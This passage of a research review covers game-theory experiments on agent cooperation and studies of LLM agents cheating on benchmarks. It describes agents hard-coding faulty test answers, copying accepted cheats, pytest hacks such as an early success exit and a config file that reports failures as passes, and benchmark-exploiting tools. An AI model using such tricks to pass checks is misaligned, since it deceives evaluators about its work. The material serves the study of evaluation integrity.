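|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| +0.75 | 7.6 | 0.83 | 129 |
| +0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| +0.25 | 4.5 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 5.2 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.5 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 654.7 | 0.01 | 393 |

Serving behaviour changed at ρ = 0, as expected in theory. The player that has just scored restarts the game, but when ρ is zero or negative, a new rally can't earn it anything and may lose it points, so it should never serve. Agents that never choose to serve still do so by accident after about 400 frames, because they occasionally make random moves. When ρ was zero or negative, the average wait before a serve was close to 400 frames or longer.

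Long rallies appeared only at much lower values. When ρ is negative, both players are penalised for every lost ball, so an endless rally is the best result for both. Yet at −0.25 and −0.5 the rallies were no longer than in the competitive game. Between −0.5 and −0.75 they jumped from about 6 hits to about 410. The later journal version, *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2017), suggests an explanation. At ρ = −0.5, a player that expects the rally to end soon would rather score and lose 0.5 than miss and lose 1. As ρ approaches −1, this advantage shrinks and players have less reason to compete.

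The number of hits varied widely around the average of 410, with a standard deviation of 535, because the agents kept the ball going indefinitely in some rallies and lost it quickly in others. The ten games show only how trained agents varied from game to game. The jump might have come at a different value in another training run.

Changing ρ in the 2015 experiments also changed the total size of the rewards. At ρ = 0, a lost ball produced one penalty of 1, whereas at ρ = +1 or −1 it produced two rewards of magnitude 1. For the 2017 version, the researchers rescaled the rewards to make the learning signal equally strong at every value of ρ. The jump still came at ρ = −0.75, although the article's text omits the minus sign.

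The 2017 version also shows that agents can learn different behaviour from the same reward when the opponent changes. An agent trained against another learning agent beat one trained against the game's built-in opponent by an average of 21 to 2. The losing agent had learned to exploit a weakness in the built-in opponent, and this strategy was little use against other opponents.

### When cooperation is hard to learn

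Pong players can cooperate by hitting the ball straight back, but other forms of cooperation take more skill. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) also studied deep Q-networks, in two games where agents must learn whether and how to cooperate.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey. When one catches it, any wolf within a set distance shares the reward, which is larger for a joint capture than for a lone one. The researchers varied the size of this team bonus and the distance within which it applied. Increasing either led to more joint captures. Some wolves learned to find each other before hunting, and others learned to find the prey and wait for their partner.

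In Gathering, two agents earn 1 point for each apple they collect. They can also fire a beam that temporarily removes a rival from play, which earns no points but leaves more apples for the shooter. The researchers kept the rewards fixed and varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a hit removed a rival. Agents fired more when apples were scarce or when removal lasted longer. A benchmark organiser could therefore make agents more aggressive without changing the reward function.

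Leibo and colleagues then played cooperative and uncooperative agents against each other and measured what each combination earned. In both games, many of the payoff tables were prisoner's dilemmas. But larger neural networks made agents less cooperative in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack, a difference that an organiser looking only at the payoff tables would have missed. Aiming the beam is harder than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone, so in each game the larger network helped agents learn the harder behaviour.

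### Telling a language model about new payoffs

All these agents learned from their rewards during training. The language models in more recent experiments are already trained and get the payoffs only from the prompt, so a new rule can affect their first move.

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) tested the prediction that multiplying every payoff by the same positive number does not change how agents play. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in English and Vietnamese, with payoffs multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10.

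The payoffs were penalties that the models had to minimise. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the cooperator 10. The 2025 paper mistakenly lists these numbers in the order that would apply to rewards, and a later study by some of the same researchers corrects the error.

GPT-4o defected more as the penalties became smaller, while Mistral Large defected more as they became larger. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no consistent pattern across the three scales. In Vietnamese with the smallest penalties, it appeared to misread the numbers and aim for higher penalties. Because the researchers tested only three scales and two languages, they could not tell much about where behaviour changed or why.

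### Ten payoff scales

The later and much larger study, *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), used ten payoff scales from 0.01 to 1,000, five models and five languages. Each model played ten rounds against a copy of itself, and both copies were told the number of rounds at the start. One line of the prompt described the player as either cooperative or selfish. The researchers ran every combination of these conditions ten times, for 10,000 games and 200,000 moves in total.

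Because the players knew which round was last, standard theory predicts that they would always defect, whatever the scale. But all five models cooperated often, and how often they did so changed with the scale. The table shows each model's percentage of cooperative moves at five of the ten scales, and the gap between its highest and lowest percentages across all ten.

| Model | ×0.01 | ×0.1 | ×1 | ×10 | ×1,000 | Gap, all ten scales |
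|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7 | 37.9 | 45.2 | 43.5 | 40.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 54.0 | 57.6 | 63.3 | 65.3 | 24.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2 | 69.4 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 68.2 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.6 | 49.4 | 41.6 | 42.2 | 41.1 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 44.0 | 80.9 | 87.7 | 86.5 | 63.6 |

Chance alone will always produce some gap between the highest and lowest of ten rates, so Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times to see how large that gap would be. For every model, the shuffled labels almost never produced a gap as wide as the observed one.

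If a benchmark ranked these models by how often they cooperate, Grok would come last at the smallest scale and first at the largest. The average of all five models would not show most of these changes. It varied by only 15.4 points across the ten scales, because some models became more cooperative as others became less so.

Scaling the payoffs had a larger effect in some prompt languages than in others. In English, Grok's cooperation rate rose from 14% at the smallest scale to 100% at ×10, while Qwen's rate in French varied by only about 8 points. Differences between languages are hard to interpret, however, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts described the payoffs as penalties but told the model to maximise its reward. That wording was the same at every scale, so it can't by itself explain a change within one language.

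Han and colleagues also compared each player's moves with four simple strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat, and win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats a move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. When more than one strategy fitted, or none did, a classifier trained on simulated games chose the closest. Between the smallest and largest scales, the share of Grok's games closest to constant defection fell from 66.5% to 8.8%, and the share closest to constant cooperation rose from 18% to 79%. The share of Gemini's games closest to constant cooperation fell from 73.8% to 51.5%, and more of its games resembled the two strategies that respond to the opponent.

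Those resemblances are loose, since about 95% of the games labelled tit for tat did not exactly follow it or any of the other three strategies. Counting the games that exactly fitted just one strategy requires no classifier and gives firmer evidence that the pattern of play changed. These games made up 17.9% of Claude's games at the two smallest scales and 3.5% at the other eight. The share also fell substantially for Gemini, Qwen and Grok, but GPT showed no clear trend.

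### Possible explanations

Gemini cooperated more than half the time at every scale, and Grok and GPT cooperated more at the largest scale than at the smallest. These results don't fit one possible explanation, that the models simply chose more randomly when the payoffs were small, as a program applying the softmax formula to each round's penalties would. Such a program would cooperate at most half the time, and less as the penalties grew, because defecting always brings the lower penalty in a single round.

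Han and colleagues tested a related model in which players copy whoever is doing well, and copy more reliably when payoffs are larger. It predicted more constant defection at the largest payoff scale than at the smallest under all 80 combinations of settings they tried. In the real games, the share closest to constant defection instead fell from 44% to 28%, mainly because of GPT and Grok.

The wording of the prompt is a more plausible cause. The story and the line describing the player stayed the same when the payoffs changed, so a model might give that text more weight when the numbers look small. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative. Qwen and Grok did so at every scale, while Claude and Gemini did the opposite at larger scales. Qwen cooperated in 79.8% of moves as a "selfish" player and 7.2%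 as a "cooperative" one.

The story may explain this odd result. It described a criminal interrogation, in which being cooperative could mean helping the other suspect or helping the police. Han and colleagues did not test this explanation by running the games again without the story.

The models may also process small decimals differently from whole numbers, partly because payoffs below 1 are rare in their training text. A small test with Gemini ruled out one simple version of this idea. Writing the same payoffs with three decimal places instead of two changed cooperation by about 1 percentage point or less, whereas moving from ×0.1 to ×1 in the three-decimal format changed it by 9.6 points. Grok's results also do not show one pattern for decimals and another for whole numbers. It cooperated in 81.5% of moves when the penalties were 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, but in 63% when they were 0, 1, 3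 and 5.

Another suggestion is that models learned from human writing to take large stakes more seriously. In experiments with people, however, higher stakes usually have modest effects, and mostly when the sums are large compared with the participants' income. The models' behaviour changed most among small payoffs, and not in the same direction for every model. Differences in how companies fine-tune their models might explain why the models responded differently. Comparing a model's behaviour before and after fine-tuning would test this.

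Errors in reading the models' answers are unlikely to be responsible. The software recorded an unreadable answer as defection after three failed attempts, but the researchers set a limit of 2% for such cases in each run. Gemini had none in 40,000 moves. The scale also affected opening moves, before either player had any history to respond to. Grok's first-round cooperation rate varied by 76 percentage points across the scales.

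*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) provides evidence that scaling payoffs does not always matter. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, models see a score for how similar the other player is to them. Multiplying the payoffs by 3 or 10 had no qualitative effect on their choices. The conflict with Han and colleagues' results is small, because the cooperation rates of the models they tested varied by about 10 percentage points or less between ×1 and ×10. Changing a game's prizes from 5 points to 50 may therefore make little difference, but converting all scores to fractions of 1 may change how agents play.

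### Changes that alter the incentives

In the same study of similarity scores, raising the benefit that a cooperating player gives its partner, without changing how much the player gives up, led models to start cooperating at lower scores.

Huynh and colleagues tested a comparable change in a three-player public goods game. In each round, every player either keeps 10 points or puts them into a shared pot. The game multiplies the pot by r and divides it equally, so each contributor gets back 10r/3 points from their own contribution. With r = 1.1, contributing leaves the player 6.33 points worse off than keeping the points, and the group 1 point better off. With r = 2.9, the player is only 0.33 points worse off and the group is 19 points better off.

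Keeping the points is the best response at both values of r, so the equilibrium does not change, but all three models contributed more as r increased. In most conditions, between 40% and 60% of players contributed at first, and the rate then fell over the ten rounds. Each curve averages only six to ten games, so the exact rates are uncertain. The increase with r suggests that models respond to how much they would lose by cooperating, even when the best response stays the same. An organiser who checks only whether a new rule changes the equilibrium could miss this change in behaviour.

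Agents' behaviour can also depend on what they see of one another. In Yao and colleagues' bidding game, groups that could see every member's bid moved towards outcomes in which nobody could gain without someone else losing, while groups that could see only the total did not. A benchmark that stops publishing individual results might therefore weaken cooperation even if it keeps the same scoring formula.

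None of these experiments changed the payoffs partway through a game, or compared language models scored on total points with the same models scored on their lead over an opponent. The Pong experiments do not show how agents respond to a mid-game change in payoffs, because the agents trained with a single value of ρ from the start and never had to unlearn earlier behaviour.

In all five models Han and colleagues tested, a player's own previous move predicted its next move better than the opponent's previous move did. If that also held after a payoff change, players might continue for several rounds as though the old payoffs still applied. Researchers could test this by changing the payoffs after round five in a random half of the games and comparing the remaining rounds with those in the unchanged half.

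### From small games to long tasks

Small games make it easier to identify a rule's effect. Researchers set the payoffs for each game and count the moves directly, so a change in the cooperation rate cannot come from re-scoring or newer entrants, as it might on a public leaderboard.

Agents have many more ways to respond to a new reward in long benchmark tasks than in these experiments. A player in a prisoner's dilemma has two moves and no checker to deceive, so the experiments cannot show whether a new reward would lead an agent to fake a test result or search for a published answer. An agent on a long task may also fail to follow a new rule because it lacks the skill, much as the smaller networks in Wolfpack were worse at learning to hunt together.

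The choice of models is another limit. Claude Haiku, GPT Nano and Gemini Flash-Lite are their developers' smaller models, and Grok ran without extended reasoning. Every model in the study by Han and colleagues also played only against itself. If different models played each other, one that barely reacts to a new rule could still change its play in response to its opponents' changes.

Group size can also change the result. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated agents that meet in pairs and earn points for choosing the same word, and kept the payoffs constant. For one pair of words, individual Llama agents preferred one, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other. The outcome became fully predictable with two agents in some cases and with about 10,000 in others. Experiments on pairs of agents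 may therefore be unreliable for predicting how a payoff change would affect a contest with hundreds of entrants.

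## Experiments that change what agents are told about accepted work

Unlike a prisoner's dilemma, a programming task has a checker that agents can deceive. Vaid gave agents programming problems with a flawed checker and varied what they were told about the work it had accepted. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each model session that submitted work once per round. Vaid preregistered every experiment, fixing its design, sample size and analysis before running it.

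### The faulty test and the shared record

The problems came from ImpossibleBench, where each problem's visible test file contains one wrong expected answer, so correct code always fails one test. Every agent had instructions not to change or bypass the tests and not to write code for particular test inputs. An agent that couldn't complete the task was to write ABORT and explain why.

Agents counted as honest if they submitted correct code that failed the faulty test, or if they aborted and reported the problem. They counted as cheating if they broke the rules to make that test pass, for instance by writing code that returned the test's wrong answer whenever its input appeared. A general formula that happened to fit every visible test counted as honest. In most experiments, a program flagged likely cheating, and language models that were not told the experimental condition then read every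 flagged submission and a tenth of the rest.

Agents in teams could also open a shared record of the code that teammates had submitted in the previous round. In most conditions, an automatic checker labelled each entry as accepted if the code passed the visible tests and rejected if it did not. Because of the faulty test, the checker accepted cheats and rejected correct code.

### How the first cheats arose and spread

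Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 133 of 408 agents (33%) cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty.

Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions that told agents that passing the visible tests meant acceptance. Of the lone agents given this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who were not given it. Being in a team does not explain the higher rate, since cheating with an empty record was also rare in a later experiment, at 0 of 155 agents in teams of 7 and 2 of 159 in teams of 256. The sentence described the checker accurately and left the ban on cheating in place, so an organiser may cause some cheating just by explaining an acceptance rule.

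Once accepted cheats appeared in the record, 94% of the agents who saw one cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The experiment did not assign agents to these two groups, so part of the gap could come from some problems being easier to cheat on. A later experiment removed this doubt by planting a set number of accepted cheats in the record, with 78 agents in each condition.

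| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first accepted cheat accounted for most of the difference in all three models, so an organiser who waits to see whether a flaw becomes common will probably act too late.

Copying also depended on who wrote the cheat and whose work it was presented as. In one comparison, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat that another agent had written, but 11 of 84 copied one written by the experimenters. All 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when it was presented as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 copied the same code when it was presented as their own earlier attempt.

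Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

### Correcting the verdict

Organisers who discover a bad entry usually correct its status. Vaid tested how such a correction affects copying, with 168 agents per condition. When the record showed a cheat as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. Adding the line "this acceptance was reversed after an audit, and K2 was penalized" reduced this to 68%. Because the line mentioned both a reversal and a penalty, the experiment can't separate their effects. Most agents also copied a cheat that was labelled as rejected from the start.

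Another experiment replaced the automatic labels with the decisions of an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, which is almost exactly what an organiser would want from a repaired checker. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated.

Correcting a verdict therefore does not undo what agents learned from seeing the work. In a public contest, the entry may have spread before anyone corrects the verdict, as when entrants to the live contest Parameter Golf copied invalid entries. Vaid did not test the obvious next step of removing the entry from the record. Removal could not affect agents that had already read the entry, and it would hide evidence that other entrants need to understand the correction.

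Organisers can also admit that a test is faulty. A note to this effect in the record lowered the share of GPT-4.1 agents that passed the test from 86% to 44%. The share fell from 61% to 32% for GPT-5.6 Terra, but only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The gap between Luna and GPT-4.1 therefore grew from 9 to 37 percentage points. Publishing a known flaw without fixing the test could change how a benchmark's entrants compare, because only some of them will stop exploiting the flaw.

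A milder disclaimer had very little effect. With a header stating that the record was for information and only described what teammates had done, 80% of GPT-4.1 agents still cheated, compared with 86% without the header.

### Carry-over to new problems

Some agents went on to a second problem with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. Each group had 84 conversations.

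The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes: the rates were 39% and 32%, with 168 agents per condition. The habit seems to have depended mainly on seeing the earlier conversation. After repairing a checker, an organiser might therefore get a cleaner result by restarting agents, even if they keep their notes, than by letting them continue.

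### Networks of 256 agents

To study how cheating spreads in a larger group, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on one problem over five rounds and could see the previous round's code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted correct code. The record had no labels, so agents were not told that the checker had accepted a cheat.

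On the first problem, when the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in networks where neighbours also knew one another, but the experiment was too small to show whether that difference was real.

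All 3,055 agents given a second problem followed the rules. The agent counts imply that they made up four of the 12 networks, so the evidence that rule-breaking spreads through large networks comes from a single programming problem.

Some agents in the networks cheated before any of their neighbours had. A follow-up experiment suggests that seeing honest work fail can encourage cheating, even when there is no cheat to copy. In that experiment, 14% of agents cheated when they saw six honest teammates whose code had failed, compared with none of those that saw an empty record.

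### Warnings from honest agents

With an unlabelled cheat in the record and no messages in the team chat, 54 of 84 agents cheated. When an honest agent posted a message that named the faulty test and repeated the rule, 18 of 84 cheated. When the cheater posted a message endorsing its method, 53 of 84 cheated, nearly the same as with no message.

A second warning reduced cheating further. When the record covered six teammates, one of whom had cheated, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

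Warnings had much less effect when the record labelled the cheat as accepted. After a warning, 82% of agents cheated when the cheat had this label, compared with 20% when it had no label. Vaid recommends warning teams before the system accepts the work, but the experiment did not vary the timing of the warning.

Where the warning appeared also mattered. When an honest agent's abort note was placed above its own code in the record, 78 of 84 agents still copied, compared with 81 of 84 without the note. A correction in a log may therefore have less effect than the same correction in the channel where agents talk. In the large networks, warnings from the planted honest agents limited cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings.

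Agents also need a way to act on a warning. Vaid cites a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which AI agents doing research together reported a cheat to the group but had no tools to stop it.

### Permission or method

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents may take the acceptance of a cheat as a sign that the system tolerates cheating. They may also learn the method from the accepted cheat, because it contains working code for a test that can't be passed without cheating.

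Changing only the label is the best way to test whether agents treat acceptance as permission, because the method they see stays the same. Agents copied the same code far more often when it was labelled accepted than when it was labelled rejected, had its acceptance reversed or had no label. Agents also cheated when they saw the sentence about acceptance without any code. In their written reasoning, they often cited the acceptance as grounds for copying, but such reasoning can leave out what drove a choice.

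Vaid also used a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. On a scale from 0, for a model working alone, to 1, for a model told that cheating was permitted, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35. The confidence intervals overlap, so this is weak support for the permission explanation.

Permission can't fully explain the cheating, because agents also copied cheats marked as rejected in the record, and cheating spread through networks with no labels. Showing agents who worked alone the code for a working cheat, with no author or label, also raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. In that experiment, presenting the code as a teammate's accepted work did not increase cheating further.

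Another experiment suggests the label and the acceptance sentence partly substitute for each other. With both present, 81 of 84 agents copied the cheat, compared with 74 when the labels were removed and 68 when the sentence was removed. An agent that knows the rule can run the visible tests to work out that the cheat would be accepted, so deleting the label removes little information. Both explanations therefore seem partly right, and an organiser would have to address both the visible code and its status.

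Phan and colleagues object to impossible tests in general, because an agent may think the assignment is broken and try to fix it. The objection is weaker here, since Vaid's instructions banned the workaround and offered a way to report the fault.

The results come from a narrow range of models and tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna accounts for 16,129 of the 20,111 agents, Claude Opus 5.5 is the only Anthropic model, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. In most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it begins. The pooled meta-analysis excluded comparisons in which nobody cheated, so its very large average effect describes models that cheat at least sometimes.

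### Hacks that spread when honest work can pass

In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that agents could solve honestly. Their checker ran each submission with pytest, a common testing tool that a submission can manipulate. One trick ends the program with a success signal before any failure registers. Another adds a configuration file that reports failed tests as passes. The researchers audited the results with a stricter checker immune to these tricks. They counted a submission as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the first checker and failed the stricter one.

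The first hacks came from two small open models. The researchers trained them on documents describing the test environment and then rewarded them for passing the weak checker. Other models, without this training, saw 3, 5 or 10 of the small models' passing submissions to different tasks before writing their own code. The table shows how often five of these other models produced a hack after seeing 10 examples.

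| Model | Examples using the configuration file | Examples using the early exit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0% |

Hu and colleagues suggest that the configuration file spread more easily than the bare exit command because it looks like reusable test equipment, while the command has no obvious connection to the task.

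In this study a Claude model copied far more than an OpenAI model, the reverse of what Vaid found. The studies used different versions of the models and different tricks, so neither supports a general ranking of the two developers. A model may also copy little because it is too weak to understand a trick or carry it out, but Vaid considers this unlikely for Claude Opus 5.5, which identified and reported the faulty test.

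GPT-5.5's low rate also depended on giving it only one attempt. When Hu and colleagues let models revise their work after a failure, GPT-5.5 produced a configuration-file hack in about 25% of the tasks it had first failed, again with ten examples. This rate excludes tasks it passed on the first attempt, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.4%. Still, it shows that testing only first submissions can miss hacks that models produce in response to the checker's feedback.

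Hacks can also spread through plans. Llama 3.3 70B copied no configuration-file hacks from code, but when given plans written by one of the trained models, it hacked 16% of problems with one attempt at each. Claude Opus 4.7, which copied hacks from code most often, hacked only about 6% with the same plans. This fits the idea that some models need a method explained in words before they can use it.

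Hu and colleagues asked separate models to approve or reject submissions. These models blocked most hacks, but most reviewers let more through when they could see that the submission had passed the weak checker. An organiser who adds a reviewer to catch a checker's mistakes should therefore consider hiding the checker's verdict from the reviewer. Even the reviewers that let almost no hacks through rejected some genuine solutions.

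### When hacks grow or die out

Hu and colleagues also derive a condition for whether a rare hack will spread as each agent learns from the previous one. Suppose that a small share x of passing submissions are hacks and that each new agent sees k passing submissions. The chance that one of them is a hack is about kx. If a single hacked example leads an agent to hack successfully with probability θ₁, then about kxθ₁ of new attempts will be hacks. Honest attempts pass at a rate of about u₀, so the share of hacks among the next agent's passing submissions is roughly kθ₁x/u₀. Each step therefore multiplies the share of hacks by

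R = kθ₁/u₀.

Hacks become more common if R is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. The calculation assumes that agents see a random selection of passing submissions and hack only after seeing a hack.

In a made-up example, each agent sees five submissions, and each hacked one leads to a new hack 10% of the time. If 80% of honest attempts pass, R is (5 × 0.1)/0.8, or about 0.63, and the hack fades. If a rule change makes the task so hard that only 25% of honest attempts pass, R rises to 2 and the hack's share doubles at each step, at least while the hack is rare. Making a benchmark harder without closing a loophole can therefore make an existing hack spread.

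The experiments support this reasoning. Across all tasks, honest solutions tended to reduce the share of hacks. On tasks that a model solved no more than half the time, hacks often persisted after their original source was gone. Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimated R was above 1 on hard tasks when the code it saw included comments justifying the hack. These justifications became more frequent and more persuasive from one agent to the next. In another test, an agent combined the work of four others into a final answer. Hacks almost never survived if an honest solution had also passed, and survived most often when none had.

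Vaid's faulty test is an extreme case of the same problem. Correct code never passed it, so the accepted work included cheats but no correct solutions. This may be one reason cheating spread so readily there.

### Instructions against cheating

Organisers can also change what they tell agents about honest work. *CheatBench*, the source of the chess experiment described earlier, covers ten categories of single-agent task. In most of them, the prompt implies that the agent should work independently, and a planted clue leads to an answer. In one task, the agent has to work out where someone took a photograph, and the image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. The agent is counted as cheating if it reads that file, but not if it only notices the clue.

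Phan and colleagues repeated the tests with one of two reminders added to the prompt. The table gives average cheating scores across the ten categories.

| Agent | Original prompt | Reminder to submit its own work | "Don't cheat!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 4% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 16% | 13% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 80% | 59% |

Muse Spark had the lowest score under the original prompt, but GPT-6 Astra had the lowest with either reminder. A short instruction can therefore change the models' ranking as well as the overall level of cheating. Mantas Mazeika, one of the benchmark's creators, told IT Brew in *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that developers have trained models to follow instructions extremely closely, and that this can cause other problems when the wording is imprecise.

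Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues obtained similar results in eight single-agent settings. Telling models not to exploit particular features of a task, or giving them a way to withdraw, substantially reduced gaming but did not end it. In one setting, which resembles the acceptance sentence, the researchers gave models a multiple-choice question and told them that the grader would probably give the most points to a particular wrong answer. This setting had one of the highest average rates of gaming.

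Training affects how models respond to such information. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four open models before and after they were trained on reasoning tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Gaming rose by 32% to 170% after the training. An announcement that had little effect on last year's entrants might therefore affect newer ones more.

Reminders may also work less well where agents can see one another's results. All of Vaid's agents had an explicit ban in their instructions, but a single accepted cheat still led most of the OpenAI agents to break it. The agents in *CheatBench* received a reminder but had no record of accepted work.

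### Why published cheating rates differ

On December 1, 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that includes a reward-hacking benchmark. GPT-6.2 Astra had a reward-hacking rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists the highest rates. Three of the models also appear in *CheatBench*.

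| Model | *CheatBench* | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |

Grok has a higher cheating rate than Gemini on one benchmark but a lower rate on the other. The gap between the benchmarks is even larger for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 47% on *CheatBench* but is one of the five models that Gray Swan places between 0.7% and 9.5%. The benchmarks present different opportunities to cheat and count different actions, so their results can differ without either being wrong.

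Studies vary widely in what they count as cheating. Phan and colleagues can count an agent that opens a planted file even if it never uses the contents, whereas Vaid generally counted only code that passed the faulty test. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, includes shortcuts such as skipping a verification step. In cybersecurity tests, *Every Model Cheats* (2026) counts failed attempts and searches that show an intention to find the answer. It describes an earlier audit that looked only at successful runs and found cheating in 16 of 464, or 3.4%. A broader definition would raise that number even if the agents behaved the same way, so the increase would be a re-scoring effect.

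Cheating rates may not be comparable even when they come from the same set of problems. The US standards agency NIST reports that some leading models cheated in most cases on impossible versions of common benchmarks. Vaid used problems from the same project, but only 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated when working alone. The models differed, and the instructions may have differed too. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 on cybersecurity tasks, where cheating included workarounds as well as actions that the rules explicitly prohibited.

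The software through which a model uses its tools, known as a harness, can matter as much as the model. Phan and colleagues found that Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in an average of 41.6% of cases across nine categories with its developer's harness, and 96.6% with a general-purpose one. If organisers introduced a new warning and a new harness together, they could not tell from the change in the cheating rate whether the warning had worked.

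## Experiments that attack and repair checkers

Researchers can test a repaired checker by regrading known exploits, which are submissions that earn credit through a flaw, or by letting an agent attack it. Regrading measures a re-scoring effect, namely whether the old exploits still earn credit. Only a new attack can show whether agents would game the checker in a new way.

Nearly all the evidence comes from one agent working against one checker. The hacker-fixer loop described below uses three agents that respond to one another's work, but they repair the benchmark rather than compete on it. The case closest to a contest is CoreWars, a programming game in which an agent's program fought fixed opponents.

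### Exposure and actual cheating

In 2026 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent to exploit eight well-known agent benchmarks. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that the agent scored 100% on six of them, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld, without solving any of the tasks.

The team then audited ten benchmarks with BenchJack, a tool that reads a benchmark's code and builds an exploit using only the information and actions available to a model in a normal run. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 219 flaws and near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. The most common serious flaws were that the agent and the checker shared an environment, and that the checker relied on output the agent could alter. Most flaws affected either one task or every task, so the number of flaws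 is a poor measure of how much an agent could gain.

These audits measure exposure, which is how much credit a determined and well-informed agent could get without doing the work. Less informed agents usually get less. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to look for shortcuts but did not show them the checkers. The models found exploits for 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%) in five benchmarks. A language model separated exploits from genuine solutions, and the researchers found no false alarms when they checked the first 49 affected tasks by hand. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, the models found exploits for 13 of 89 tasks, whereas BenchJack exploited nearly all of them.

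Agents cheat much less often when nobody asks them to. CAISI, the AI evaluation centre at NIST, searched its stored transcripts for unprompted cheating in single-agent tests. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report lower bounds on the share of runs that succeeded by cheating. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real bugs in open-source software, models succeeded by looking up newer code in 0.1% of runs and by disabling checks in 0.2%. By contrast, BenchJack's exploit worked on nearly every task in the same benchmark.

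The highest rate CAISI found was 4.8%, on its internal version of CVE-Bench. The tasks require agents to attack a server through a specified software vulnerability, but some agents overwhelmed the server with data instead. Other tests have produced much higher rates. Zhong and colleagues cite the evaluation group METR's finding that OpenAI's o3 reward-hacked in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks.

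Exposure is therefore a poor estimate of how much cheating has already affected a leaderboard. Exposure matters more in a contest with a shared record, where other agents can copy the first exploit.

### The hacker-fixer loop

Repairing one flaw in a task may leave others in place. In one task in the audit by Zhong and colleagues, agents had to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed it in three unrelated ways: with fake software packages, with a fake process, and with a fake program that reported the expected resolutions. Blocking any one of these would have left the other two working.

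The hacker-fixer loop therefore repeats the attack after every repair. Before it starts, an agent called the solver tries the original task up to four times, and the researchers drop any task it can't complete. Each round then has three steps:

1. An agent called the hacker tries to pass the checker without doing the task. It has up to three attempts, and later attempts can draw on summaries of earlier failures. If all three fail, the loop ends and the task counts as robust against that hacker.
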